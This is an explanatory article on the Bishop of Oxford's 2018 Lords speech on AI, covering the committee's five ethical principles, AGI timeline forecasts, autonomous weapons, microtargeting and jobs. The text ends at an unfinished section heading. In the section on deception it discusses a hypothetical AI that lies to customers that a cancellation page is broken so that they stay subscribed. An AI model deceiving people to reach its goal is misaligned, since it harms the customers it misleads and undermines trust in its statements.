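# The Bishop of Oxford's speech in the House of Lords debate on artificial intelligence, 19 November 2018

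## The committee, its report and the speech

On the afternoon of 19 November 2018, Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, spoke for about six minutes on artificial intelligence (AI) in the House of Lords, the unelected second chamber of the UK Parliament. The House was debating *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?*, a report by a committee on which he had served. Croft argued that the harms AI was already causing deserved more attention than those it might cause in the distant future. He asked the Government to affirm five ethical principles for AI and called for a wider public debate on how to live well with technology. In his last speech in the House, in July 2026, he asked what ministers were doing to show their willingness to slow AI development (Diocese of Oxford, *Bishop's last speech in House of Lords*).

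Croft, a theologian by training, wrote his doctorate at Durham on the identity of the individual in the Book of Psalms and later ran Cranmer Hall, the theological college there, according to the Church Times' *Bishop of Oxford announces his retirement* (2025). He became Bishop of Sheffield in 2009, entered the Lords in October 2013 and moved to Oxford in 2016. Bishops sit in the Lords because the Church of England is the established church. Five, including the Archbishops of Canterbury and York, hold seats because of their office, as UK Parliament's *Bishops* explains, and another 21 qualify mainly by length of service. Bishops give up their seats when they retire from their dioceses, as Croft did in July 2026.

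### The committee and its report

A select committee is a group of members whom the House appoints to take evidence on a subject and report back. The Lords appointed the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 29 June 2017 to study the economic, ethical and social implications of progress in AI. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, chaired it. Its 13 members included the sociologist Lord Giddens, the film producer Lord Puttnam and the Labour peer Lord Hollick, whose figures on jobs Croft later took up.

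The committee called for evidence that July and received 223 written submissions. Between October and December it heard 57 witnesses in 22 sessions (House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, *AI in the UK*, 2018). Its members also visited DeepMind, the London AI company that Google owns, and met researchers at Cambridge. The firm ASI Data Science taught them to program a neural network, a kind of software that learns patterns from examples. When the report came out on 16 April 2018, Croft headlined his own account of the inquiry "The Only Way Is Ethics" (Croft, *Bishop of Oxford on Developing Artificial Intelligence in the UK*, 2018).

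The committee dealt almost entirely with narrow AI, meaning systems that perform specific tasks. It saw "little to no progress" towards machines with the full range of human abilities, and it judged the real opportunities and risks to be "far more mundane, yet still pressing". The whole committee therefore favoured a focus on present problems before Croft made it the theme of his speech.

Clement-Jones counted 74 recommendations. Several were economic, such as a growth fund for small companies and a review of how far large technology firms were monopolising data. Others dealt with schools, retraining and the health service. The committee wanted industry to tell consumers when AI was making significant or sensitive decisions about them, and it asked the Law Commission to examine who is liable when an AI system causes harm. It also proposed five principles as the basis for an AI code. The code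 would be a statement of ethics shared by developers and users, and would have no legal force of its own. In a 2026 debate, Clement-Jones credited Croft with proposing these principles. Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Oxford takes part in debate on role of AI* (2026) includes extracts from that debate.

Two ministers, Sam Gyimah and Margot James, sent the Government's response on 27 June 2018, and UK Parliament's *Government responds to report by Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) announced it the next day. Governments have undertaken to answer Lords committees within two months if possible, and this response took about eleven days longer. Clement-Jones called the response "a mixed scorecard" when he opened the November debate. Ministers had accepted that public trust needed an ethical approach and had committed to a national retraining scheme. He was less happy with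 the health department, which had given only qualified support to transparency, and with the education department, which he found defensive about skills shortages. He was "deeply" worried that the Ministry of Defence still relied on a definition of autonomous weapons that no other country shared.

### What a take-note debate can do

By then the committee no longer existed. Under the *Companion to the Standing Orders*, the House of Lords' rulebook, a committee set up for a single inquiry ends when it reports. The House normally debates the report once the Government has replied, so the debate was the former members' chance to press ministers together, in public, on what the Government had and had not accepted.

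Clement-Jones moved that the House "takes note" of the report. Under House of Lords rules, such a motion must be worded neutrally, and members cannot amend it. The House usually agrees to it without a vote, since opposing it has no significance. A resolution becomes the formal opinion of the House if passed, but a take-note motion does not. The debate therefore could not put the Lords on record as wanting an AI code, nor could it make the Government adopt one. A Minister did have to respond at the end, and anything a speaker wanted from the Government had to come through that reply. Hansard, the official and lightly edited record of what members say, would include every question and answer.

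### The speech in order

Croft spoke from 15:49 to 15:55, according to the copy of Hansard at Parallel Parliament (2018). He was the fifth speaker and the fourth from the committee. Lord Kakkar, a professor of surgery, had just asked how the Government would deal with seven challenges facing AI in the health service. Lord Reid of Cardowan spoke next, on who should be accountable for what a machine does.

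After thanking Clement-Jones and the committee's staff, Croft told the House that he had at first lost sleep over conscious machines, killer robots and artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual tasks. He said those risks were "probably more than a generation away". Once the inquiry got under way, he lost sleep instead over how AI was already reshaping political life, employment, education, healthcare, the economy, entertainment, the professions and commerce.

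He said that political campaigns across the world were using AI for "microadvertising", more often called microtargeting, which means using data about small groups or individuals to choose messages for them. He thought this was changing both political debate and people's perceptions of truth.

On employment, Croft referred to Hollick's speech from earlier in the afternoon. Hollick had said that call centres employed a little under a million people, and had cited an industry expert's forecast that AI answering systems would replace 40% of those jobs by 2020 and 70% by 2025. Croft expected the losses to fall unevenly across the country. In the Dearne Valley, in his former diocese of Sheffield, the new industries on the old coalfield were warehousing and call centres, and he expected "immense disruption" there within a decade.

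Croft then said that use of AI had run well ahead of public awareness and debate. He used to picture AI as the Terminator robot, but now thought of a virtual supermarket loyalty card, silently collecting data from most of a person's dealings with technology for companies to sell and reuse, often covertly. He said the benefits were significant, the risks were very real, and both were already present. He warned that the benefits might not arrive if the public lost trust.

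Expert witnesses from every sector had asked for a stronger ethical strand in how the UK developed and used AI, and for a much stronger role for government and civil society (organisations outside the state and business, such as charities, churches and unions). Croft presented the AI code as the committee's answer. He wanted government and civil society to set benchmarks, encourage good practice and give citizens and consumers more of a voice, but "not necessarily to regulate". He quoted Stephen Cave, director of the Leverhulme Centre at Cambridge, who had said at the report's launch that technology entrepreneurs had spent a decade living by the mantra "move fast and break things". Cave said that some things were too important to break, and named democracy, equality and social cohesion, which Croft added were in danger.

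He then went through the five principles:

- AI should serve the common good and benefit humanity, "not the profit of the few".
- AI should be intelligible and fair. People always need to know when they are dealing with a machine, and on what principles it makes decisions.
- Data rights and privacy need protection, because human flourishing and mental health depend on them.
- Everyone needs the right to the best education, the only antidote the committee had found to AI's uneven effects on work.
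- Machines should not have "the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings".

Croft added the phrase about profit. The committee's wording, published in UK Parliament's *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords Committee* (2018), mentions the common good and the benefit of humanity but not profit.

In his last minute or so, Croft backed the Government's ambition to lead the world in the ethics of AI and singled out its new Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), which would advise ministers on the governance of data and AI. He said the country also needed "a vigorous public debate" about what being human means now that AI is here, and another about living well with new technology, with a stronger voice for civil society in both. He ranked how to live well with technology among the most urgent questions of the age, after climate change. He then asked whether the Minister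 could tell the House that the Government's motto "remains to move fast and mend things".

Croft made two requests of the Minister. Much the more important was for the Government to affirm the five principles that afternoon, which would have given the public a statement against which to measure official conduct later. Croft phrased this softly, as something "it would be good to see". His only direct question was about the motto, a play on the slogan in Cave's remark. The word "remains" implies that the Government already had such a motto, though Croft did not say where ministers had adopted it. The Minister could have agreed to the motto without changing any policy.

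### Hansard and the blog

The version of the speech that the Diocese of Oxford posted on Croft's blog the day after the debate is shorter than the text in Hansard. The Hansard text at Parallel Parliament matches the one in Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Oxford calls for vigorous public debate on impact of artificial intelligence* (2018) word for word, apart from a few commas, so copying errors do not explain the difference. The blog version may be Croft's prepared script, which he expanded on as he spoke. Some phrases found only in Hansard, such as "it really did" after the remark about lying awake, sound improvised.

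| Passage | Hansard | Blog |
|---|---|---|
| Distance of AGI and similar risks | "probably more than a generation away" | "a generation away and probably more" |
| Warehouse and call-centre jobs | "immense disruption in the next decade" | "a massive proportion of those jobs will go in the next decade" |
| What needs a stronger ethical strand | "AI" | "narrow artificial intelligence" |
| What people need to know | When they are dealing with a machine, and the principles on which it decides | When they are dealing with a machine |
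| After the quotation from Cave | "and they are in danger" | No comment |
| When the Government should affirm the principles | "this afternoon" | No time given |

The wording on jobs matters most to anyone checking Croft's forecasts. Disruption can mean that work changes, moves or gets worse, whereas in the blog Croft attributed to Hollick a flat prediction of job losses. That prediction fairly summarises the call-centre figures, but Hollick got them from an unnamed industry expert, and he had opened his speech by warning that there was as yet "no substantive body of evidence" on AI's effects.

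Croft's two estimates of distant risk are worded similarly but differ in meaning. On the blog, he gives a full generation as a firm minimum and says the risk is probably further away than that. In Hansard, "probably" applies to the whole estimate, so an earlier arrival is unlikely but possible.

The word "narrow" changes less than it seems to, because the committee had stated in its report that "AI" meant narrow AI unless it specified otherwise. The addition to the principle of intelligibility matters more. A company could satisfy the blog version by labelling its chatbot as a machine, but under the Hansard version it would also have to explain how the system reaches its decisions, which is much harder. Hansard's wording takes precedence where the two texts differ, because it is the official record of what Croft told the House.

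### The appointment to the CDEI board

A note under the blog text gives "Tuesday 18 November" as the date the Government appointed Croft to the board of the CDEI. The weekday is right but the date is wrong, since 18 November 2018 was a Sunday and the Government published the names on Tuesday 20 November. Its announcement, *Stellar new board appointed to lead world-first Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*, describes the Digital Secretary, Jeremy Wright, as confirming the appointments "today". On 21 November, in an exchange that appears in Parallel Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018), Clement-Jones referred to "the debate on Monday". Croft therefore praised the Centre on Monday 19 November, the day before the Government announced his appointment to its board.

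Wright named eleven people to serve under the chair, Roger Taylor, who had founded the healthcare data firm Dr Foster. They included the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi, the fertility expert Lord Winston and Baroness Rock, another former member of the select committee. Richard Sargeant came from ASI Data Science, which had given the committee its lesson in neural networks. The department had run an open competition for the posts over the summer, so Croft had presumably applied well before the debate. He did not mention the Centre's board in his speech. But his praise took up only one clause, and that afternoon Clement-Jones had already credited the Government with progress at the Centre, so the appointment is a weak reason to discount what Croft said.

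The term was two years from 26 November 2018, but Croft told the Lords in May 2022 that he had served for three years. Church in Parliament reproduced that speech in *Bishop of Oxford speaks in a debate on artificial intelligence* (2022). Clement-Jones congratulated Croft and Rock two days after the 2018 debate and said he was sure they would "keep the flame of our conclusions alive".

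## Present harms and distant risks

Croft made his case for the present by describing what kept him awake at night, and he left his listeners to draw the conclusion. Set out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. Conscious machines, killer robots and AGI are probably more than a generation away.
2. AI is already reshaping politics, work and privacy.
3. Attention therefore belongs mainly on the present.

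The conclusion also assumes that a distant danger can wait, which depends on how long the preparations take. If AGI were 30 years off, and the necessary laws, treaties and safety research took 25, governments could wait only five years before starting. They would also have to allow for error in the 30-year estimate. Lord Henley, the minister who answered the debate, came close to this point when he said the country should be ready for "a whole range of possibilities" over the next 20 or 30 years, but he was explaining the Government's industrial strategy, not answering Croft.

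Croft's argument is stronger if he meant that public attention is limited and frightening stories take up too much of it. Baroness Grender, another committee member, told the House that the Daily Mail had run a headline warning that killer robots could become a reality, even though the committee had made clear that its report was not about robots. Croft was arguing about how much attention distant risks should get, and his fifth principle shows that he did not want to ignore them altogether.

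### From the Terminator to the loyalty card

The Terminator is a single, visibly hostile machine, whereas people carry a loyalty card willingly. It gives them discounts and lets the supermarket learn what they buy. Croft's "virtual" card lacks most of what makes a real one tolerable, because nobody knowingly signs up for it at one shop in return for a known reward, and the data is often collected covertly.

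Baroness Kidron, a film director who campaigns on children's safety online, explained why such data is worth collecting. In the debate text at Parallel Parliament, she recalls an engineer in Silicon Valley telling her that people might have authored their data, but that the companies owned everything it implied about them and others. A list of purchases is worth much less than a good guess about the buyer's health, mood or politics. Grender had found that people also fail to recognise ordinary software as AI. A group of parents lost interest when she talked to them about AI, but all of them said they used a phone app to check when the bus was coming.

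The image of the loyalty card leaves out automated decisions, since a card only collects data. Lord Rees of Ludlow, the astronomer, was more concerned about decisions. He said that people sentenced to prison, recommended for surgery or given a poor credit rating would expect to see the reasons and be able to contest them, even if machines made better decisions on average. Croft's principle of intelligibility covers such cases, and by 2026 he was talking about job applicants whom AI had turned down.

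### AGI and conscious machines

Croft gave a single estimate for three very different things. Other speakers held a wide range of views on AGI. Lord Giddens thought there were "good logical reasons" why AI that mimics or surpasses human intelligence would never arrive, but he did not give those reasons. He expected deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, to change society by spreading everywhere rather than by becoming general.

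Rees thought it would be rash to predict how much AI could transform life in 20 years, because few people 20 years earlier had foreseen what smartphones would do. He mentioned DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero, which had reached its goal several years before its creators expected. He also cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who thought the bolder projections would remain science fiction for a long time. Rees's refusal to name a date has held up better than the predictions of Giddens, who said "never", and Croft, who said "generation".

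If a generation is 25 to 30 years, Croft was saying that AGI would probably not arrive before the mid-2040s. Forecasters in 2026 disagreed sharply about this. The earliest dates came from Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They focused on what they call a superhuman AI researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the best human researchers working without AI. All of them think this will likely come in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. They also put the chance of AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35–65%.

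They relied mainly on a rough estimate for one company, Anthropic, by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR judged that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, from which Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of that speed-up by November was under 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model. In the model runs that matched it, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

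A much larger panel gave far later dates in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, between 20 April and 11 May. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
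- It costs no more than five times as much as the human labour.

The institute then asked how likely most of the panel was to agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. The median estimate was 80% among both experts and superforecasters. The median date, if this happened, was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

The difference in definitions does not explain a gap of two decades, because AI that beat top experts at virtually everything would easily pass the panel's test of ability, although it might take longer to go on sale at a low enough price. Timing explains some of the gap, since the panel answered about six months before the November forecast. The panel may also have been too cautious. Its median forecast was that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. The best result when the survey opened was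 1.5 hours. Most of the predicted increase had happened by 8 May 2026, three days before the survey closed, when METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

Even the panel's later dates give little support for waiting. The median expert put a 25% chance on AGI by 2039, assuming it comes this century. Multiplying that by the 80% chance that it does gives roughly one chance in five by 2039, 21 years after Croft spoke. His "probably more than a generation" is just about defensible on those numbers, but badly wrong on the November forecast. A government that accepted his estimate would still have had reason to prepare for an earlier arrival.

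It is harder to estimate when machines might become conscious, because there is no agreed test for consciousness. Lord Reid warned the House that companies would make machines imitate emotion long before machines could feel any, since customers respond to it. He gave the example of the recorded voice that is "sorry" to announce a late train. Because of such imitation, a machine's behaviour is weak evidence that it feels anything. Whether a machine could be conscious at all remains unresolved, so Croft's estimate on this point cannot be confirmed or refuted.

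### Autonomous weapons

Killer robots were the item on Croft's list that least deserved to be called distant. These autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without a human decision each time, though states dispute the exact definition. Less than half an hour after Croft sat down, Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former defence secretary, gave his whole speech to the subject. He told the House that he was a consultant to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to reduce the danger from weapons of mass destruction.

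Browne complained about how slowly governments were moving. He said the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty against excessively cruel or injurious weapons, had been considering since 2016 whether to control autonomous weapons, and had given the work to a group of government experts. Almost every delegate argued that humans should keep ultimate control, but in August 2018 the group again failed to agree a definition and again recommended that it meet the following year.

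The treaty's members were due to meet in Geneva later that week, and Browne wanted them to begin proper negotiations. He passed on experts' fears that the weapons could start arms races, make states more willing to use force and cause serious mistakes in cities. The select committee had admitted that it lacked the time to cover military AI properly, and Browne asked the Lords to set up a full inquiry at once. He also wanted members of both Houses and the wider public to take part in the discussion, which he thought too important to leave to soldiers and technical experts.

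Browne and Clement-Jones both objected to the Ministry of Defence's definition of autonomous weapons, but they described it in opposite ways. According to Parallel Parliament, Clement-Jones said the ministry distinguished between automated and autonomous weapons. Browne said the definition depended on there being no difference between "automatic" and "autonomous". Clement-Jones's description better explains the complaint, because a government that reserves "autonomous" for a very narrow class of weapons can oppose autonomous weapons while developing drones that other countries would call autonomous. Clement-Jones worried that the UK was developing such drones. Browne's practical objection holds whichever description is right, because British diplomats could not easily help negotiate a shared definition while using their own.

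Croft's estimate also depends on what "killer robot" means, which he did not specify. A machine with human-like understanding that chooses its own wars may well have been a generation away in 2018, but a drone that picks its own target was much closer.

Henley said only that the Government continued "to engage across government and internationally", and that his colleagues in the Foreign Office would take note of Browne's remarks. Browne had predicted that the experts' discussion would never end, and so far he has been right. On 21 November 2026, eight years later, ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that the latest Geneva meeting had produced no firm commitment to rein in the weapons. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and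 Russia had weakened the agreement, which left open whether any future measures would be legally binding.

Many governments wanted more. Halfway through the treaty's review conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. In *Killer robots*, for the American broadcaster NPR, Foulkes (2026) reported humanitarian groups' warnings that military AI was advancing far faster than diplomacy. Ten years of talks have produced no binding rule, even though most delegates accepted the principle of human control early on. This is the clearest evidence that governments cannot safely wait until a risk is close before acting on it.

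### Microtargeting

Croft had claimed that microtargeting was already routine and was changing political debate and people's perceptions of truth. Other speakers shared his concern. Lord St John of Bletso mentioned Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Viscount Hanworth said that greater processing power had made personalised campaign messages far more powerful and widespread, though they were not new in kind. Giddens spoke of a crisis of democracy in many countries and linked it to fake news.

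None of them offered a measurement of the effect. A campaign can spend heavily on targeted messages that change few minds, so its spending shows only that it believed in them. To isolate the effect of targeting, researchers would need to show some voters a message chosen from their personal data, show the others the same good message, and compare how far opinions moved. Without the second group, they could mistake the effect of a persuasive message for the effect of targeting. Even that experiment would not settle Croft's larger claim about truth, because public debate suffers if neighbours see contradictory promises from the same party, whether or not any of them changes their vote.

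The Government treated the question as open. Clement-Jones told the House that the new Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation was starting two studies, one on microtargeting and one on bias. Croft had good reason in 2018 to call microtargeting a present concern, but he described its effects more confidently than the evidence in his speech justified.

### Call centres and the Dearne Valley

Croft's point about jobs was mainly about geography. Hollick had told the House that call centres and large distribution centres often stood in former manufacturing areas, so AI now threatened many of the jobs that had replaced those lost earlier. The Dearne Valley fitted this pattern. Hollick thought automated warehouses would keep only a few maintenance, caretaking and software staff.

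The forecast Hollick quoted was unusually easy to test because it had numbers and dates. It implied that AI answering systems would replace nearly 400,000 call-centre jobs by 2020 and nearly 700,000 by 2025. The first figure was almost certainly much too high. Fluent, open-ended conversation with a machine did not reach a mass public until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

By 2025 the technology was far better suited to the work, but for the forecast to come true, more than two-thirds of a large industry's jobs still had to disappear within seven years. Ministers did not describe losses on that scale in 2026. In June that year Baroness Lloyd of Effra, replying for the Government, said that AI "may be changing patterns of hiring in some occupations", according to Church in Parliament. Her remark does not show how many call-centre jobs were lost, and even a large fall would not by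 itself prove the forecast right, because companies also cut these jobs by moving them abroad or sending customers to a website.

Hollick said that predictions of job losses across the economy ran from 10% to nearly 40% of the workforce, and that after counting new jobs the net loss might be anything from nil to 30%. The Earl of Erroll doubted the gloomier figures, recalling that people had once expected bookkeeping software to make accountants redundant. Henley cited an analysis by the consultancy Deloitte that found jobs at low risk of automation had grown faster than jobs at high risk between 2001 and 2015. The new low-risk jobs also paid considerably more, on average, than the jobs they replaced.

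However, national averages do not refute Croft's claim that the disruption would be uneven. A well-paid new job in London is little help to a warehouse worker in South Yorkshire who cannot move. Hollick had also said that when less skilled workers lost their jobs to automation, their new jobs were usually worse paid and less secure. Croft's claim was more cautious than the call-centre forecast and could be true even if the forecast was wrong.

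### Croft's speeches of May and June 2026

In 2026 Croft returned to both the present harms and the distant risks he had earlier contrasted, within three weeks. On 19 May he spoke in the debate on the King's Speech, in which the monarch reads out the Government's plans for new laws (Church in Parliament, *King's Speech Debate*, 2026). He said that job displacement was already showing up in statistics, and he raised abuse through chatbots, the spread of AI in warfare and growing concern about the international competition to develop general AI. He then asked the minister where the laws were that would restrain the development of superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people.

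This was a considerable change from 2018, when he had treated AGI as a worry he had put aside. Now he wanted legislation on something even more powerful. He still cared about present harms, which took up most of his speech, but he no longer treated them as competing with distant risks for attention. Companies were already racing to build general AI, so governments had to deal with the race now, however long it might take.

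Baroness Smith of Malvern replied for the Government. She acknowledged that AI capabilities were "accelerating rapidly" and could bring serious risks, but said that existing regulators already covered most AI systems at the point of use. She added that the Government's security institute was working with leading developers to find weaknesses in their models. None of this met Croft's request, because he had asked about the stage at which a company builds a system, and regulation at the point of use applies later, when a bank or a hospital starts using it.

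On 5 June, in a debate on AI and society that the Archbishop of Canterbury had called, Croft returned to warehouses and call centres, and added transport, coding and entry-level jobs in the professions. He said all of these were seeing "vast reductions in the workforce". He gave no figures, but cited the views of 100 young people, mostly sixth-formers, whom the diocese had invited to its clergy conference. Their greatest worry about technology was its effect on their future jobs. Croft asked for more investment in entry-level work and for people to have a larger part in deciding who gets hired.

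Lord Markham, a Conservative, replied that societies had adapted to such changes before. Manufacturing employment had fallen steeply in the 20th century, he said, and greater wealth had created jobs that nobody had imagined, from software engineer to personal trainer. What happened in the Dearne Valley partly supports his argument, because new industries did come after the mines closed. It also shows the argument's weakness, because the new jobs were among those that Croft and Hollick expected machines to take next. Hollick had warned in 2018 that losses generally come before the replacements, so jobs that appear by 2050 may come too late for a school-leaver looking for work in 2026.

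Lloyd was more cautious than either of them. She said the trends were complex and had no single cause, and that a new AI and Future of Work Unit was monitoring jobs, wages and opportunity in real time. The Government would not assume outcomes but would "track closely, assess rigorously and act early where needed". Those aims are in tension, because clear evidence that AI has closed off entry-level jobs will come only after some young people have failed to get them.

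## A code of five principles in place of new law

For the harms he described, Croft wanted the AI code and not, for the time being, a new law. The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence worded the code's five principles as follows:

1. AI "should be developed for the common good and benefit of humanity".
2. AI "should operate on principles of intelligibility and fairness".
3. AI "should not be used to diminish the data rights or privacy" of anyone, whether "individuals, families or communities".
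4. All citizens "have the right to be educated" so that they can "flourish mentally, emotionally and economically alongside artificial intelligence".
5. Nobody should vest in AI "the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings".

A company that signed the code could not carry out the fourth principle, because that principle promises education that only the state can provide. Croft wrote in April 2018 that government was responsible for providing it.

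Croft's paraphrase in the Lords was more pointed than the committee's first principle. Hardly anyone objects to AI that benefits humanity, and a company can say that any useful product does so. Croft added "not the profit of the few", which raised the question of who gains most. He also asked for AI's power to go to "the great problems of the age", which the principle does not mention. Both ideas came from his earlier writing.

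### Who wrote the principles

Clement-Jones remarked that Croft had proposed the principles. Grender said something similar in the 2018 debate, when she credited Croft with steering the committee "over a mountain of AI evidence" on them. Croft wrote only that "the Committee shaped" them after listening to people from industry, universities and regulators.

His articles show how the list developed. *Artificial Intelligence* (Croft, August 2017) discusses privacy, work, political messaging, weapons and superintelligence, but offers no principles. *Tough questions for technology* (Croft, January 2018) sets out eight issues for public policy. In it, he warned of the harm AI could do "if it is used solely for profit" and wanted codes of good practice to be universal. He said the committee was just beginning to distil its evidence.

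The next month, on 27 February, Croft presented a list of principles called "the Ten Commandments of AI" at a Westminster policy seminar, according to *Top priest shares 'The Ten Commandments of A.I.' for ethical computing* (Middleton, 2018). The full text, in Christian Today's *Bishop issues '10 commandments of Artificial Intelligence'*, includes a close counterpart to each of the five principles. The table compares these counterparts with the committee's version and with what Croft told the Lords.

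| Croft's list, February 2018 | Committee's report, April 2018 | Croft in the Lords, November 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Designed for all, to benefit humanity | For the common good and benefit of humanity | Adds "not the profit of the few" |
| Transparent, fair and "well signposted" | Intelligible and fair | People "always need to know" when they are interacting with machines |
| Must not "transgress" data rights and privacy | Must not "diminish" them | Protecting them is vital to flourishing and mental health |
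| A right to be "adequately educated" | A right to be educated | A right to "the best education" |
| No autonomous power to "hurt or destroy" | Adds "deceive" | Keeps all three verbs |
| Governments should direct the best research at urgent problems | No equivalent principle | AI should go to "the great problems of the age" |

The other four commandments covered inequality, crime and the subversion of democracy, the replacement of human labour, and the need to consider ethics at every stage of development.

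The committee ordered its report to be printed on 13 March, two weeks after the seminar. Some phrases in the two lists, such as flourishing "mentally, emotionally" and economically, are too similar to be a coincidence. Croft could have taken them from a committee draft already in circulation, but Clement-Jones's account makes it more likely that the committee took them from Croft. Croft probably supplied most of the language, and his colleagues cut and edited it. In November he put back some of what they had removed.

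### Resemblance and influence abroad

Clement-Jones went further in the same June 2026 speech, which Church in Parliament reproduces. He said the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, and of the G20 group of large economies included the five principles "in substance". The OECD's members adopted their principles in May 2019, and the G20 drew on them a month later.

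The OECD's 2019 text does resemble the committee's five principles. It covers human well-being, fairness, privacy and transparency, and it calls for developers to make people aware when they are interacting with AI. It also recommends that governments give people the skills they need for changing work. But it has no equivalent of the committee's flat ban on autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive, and calls instead for systems to be robust, secure and safe. Unlike the committee's five, it includes a principle of accountability.

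The Lords report's influence on the OECD's principles is harder to establish. The report came out 13 months earlier, so influence is possible, but similar lists were already common. The committee described principles from IBM and the accounting software company Sage, both published in 2017, and work by the engineers' institute IEEE. The innovation charity Nesta had published ten draft principles for public bodies in February 2018. People drafting ethical codes in those years were reading much the same material and would have reached similar conclusions without copying one another.

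A distinctive phrase shared by both texts, or drafting papers that cited the Lords report, would be good evidence of influence. The OECD's text does not include the fifth principle, the most distinctive part of the committee's list. Clement-Jones's claim therefore fairly describes what the documents have in common, but it remains unproved that the OECD and G20 got their ideas from the committee.

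### Machines that pass as people

Croft's rule that people "always need to know" when they are interacting with machines went well beyond the committee's proposal for voluntary notices about "significant or sensitive decisions". It would also cover a conversation with a chatbot that makes no decisions, while the committee's notices would cover a loan refusal by bank software that the applicant never interacted with.

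A short story at the start of the committee's report describes a case that the two approaches would treat differently. A customer rings the bank after an alert about suspicious activity, and someone called Sarah helps to order a new card. The customer then realises that Sarah is software. Under the committee's scheme, the bank could decide that replacing a card was neither significant nor sensitive and not tell the customer about the software, but Croft's rule would require it to do so.

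In April 2018 Croft gave the more worrying example of chatbots that already offered cognitive behavioural therapy, sometimes for money. He asked what would stop them from exploiting vulnerable people as they became better at imitating humans. He thought the first generation of developers was mainly very ethical, but wrote that "regulation and monitoring" would be needed for the next. He was less firm in November, when he asked government and civil society "not necessarily to regulate".

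Taken literally, "always" is too broad. The same story includes AI that sorts emails, predicts traffic and chooses what a supermarket stocks, and people notified of each use would soon stop reading the notices. The rule makes most sense where someone could mistake a machine for a person. For decisions, a threshold like the committee's is more practical, but a voluntary scheme leaves each company to judge which of its own decisions are sensitive. The committee knew that such schemes could fail. It called AdChoices, an advertising industry scheme for informing people about targeted adverts, "largely ineffective" and told industry to learn from it.

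### Deception without clear intentions

Deceiving someone ordinarily means causing a false belief on purpose, so the fifth principle is difficult to apply to software. In April 2018, Croft gave cyberwarfare and covert attempts to change public opinion as examples of deception. In such cases, people generally choose the lie and use AI to spread it. But the principle refers to "autonomous" power, which suggests cases where nobody chose the lie.

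Lord Reid explained in the 2018 debate that machine learning systems sometimes solve a problem by a method their designers did not intend, much as people find ways to cheat a system. For example, a company might train an AI system to keep subscribers, and the system might learn that customers stop trying to cancel if it tells them the cancellation page is broken. No employee would have decided to lie, and it is unclear whether the system has intentions.

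The principle may not apply to this system if deception requires an intention, but if any false belief is enough, it also applies to a satnav with an out-of-date map. A workable test between these two is whether a system regularly produces false beliefs because they help it reach its goal. Investigators could change the goal and see whether the false statements stopped. By this test, the subscription system deceives and the satnav does not. A poker program that bluffs also deceives, so the code would need an exception for people who have agreed to be fooled.

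The idea of "vesting" a power is also hard to apply to deception, because developers do not grant the power to deceive as a separate permission. Any system that can speak persuasively can also mislead. Developers could promise to test for deception and limit it, but they could hardly leave the ability out. The committee did not define "vesting", so anyone judging whether a company had kept to the code would have had to define it themselves.

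### The case for a code

Some of the committee's witnesses thought existing law was enough, some wanted regulation at once, and others preferred to introduce it in stages. Few could say what specific rules they had in mind. Jerry Fishenden, a visiting professor at Surrey, pointed out that if the law covered only "AI" software, some suppliers might stop using the label. The committee concluded that blanket AI-specific regulation would be inappropriate "at this stage" and that existing regulators knew their own sectors best. In opening the debate, Clement-Jones gave the financial, competition, data protection and communications regulators as examples.

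A code could set a common standard, which those regulators could not easily do separately. Companies were writing their own principles, and Kriti Sharma of Sage told the committee that this would not work if each acted alone. Some public bodies were reluctant to share data with companies because they did not know what was acceptable. A common standard with checklists and worked examples would make that clear.

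The code, which Croft called a "benchmark" in the debate, could also be enforced to some extent. The committee suggested that an outside body, such as the CDEI, could check whether signatories kept to the code and withdraw its seal of approval in extreme cases. It added that the code could later become the basis for legislation. The voluntary code was therefore a first stage that might help Parliament work out what a good law would contain.

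The code's weak point was compliance. When the committee asked Timothy Lanfear of the chipmaker Nvidia how the company made sure that staff followed its ethical principles, he struggled to answer because, he said, "as a technologist it is not my core thinking". Mike Lynch, a software entrepreneur, argued that voluntary measures could not work while people disagreed about what was acceptable, and that only law would be enough. A shared code would settle what was acceptable, but companies could still ignore it.

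Hollick told the House that the committee, on its visit to DeepMind, had heard that Google had undertaken to keep DeepMind's healthcare business within DeepMind and in London. Google absorbed the business the week before the debate. Clement-Jones said that DeepMind was also winding up its independent review panel. The case shows how little outsiders could do when a company broke its word, though one case cannot show how often companies do so. Losing a seal of approval would probably not have changed Google's decision.

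### Objections from Reid, Kidron and Stevenson

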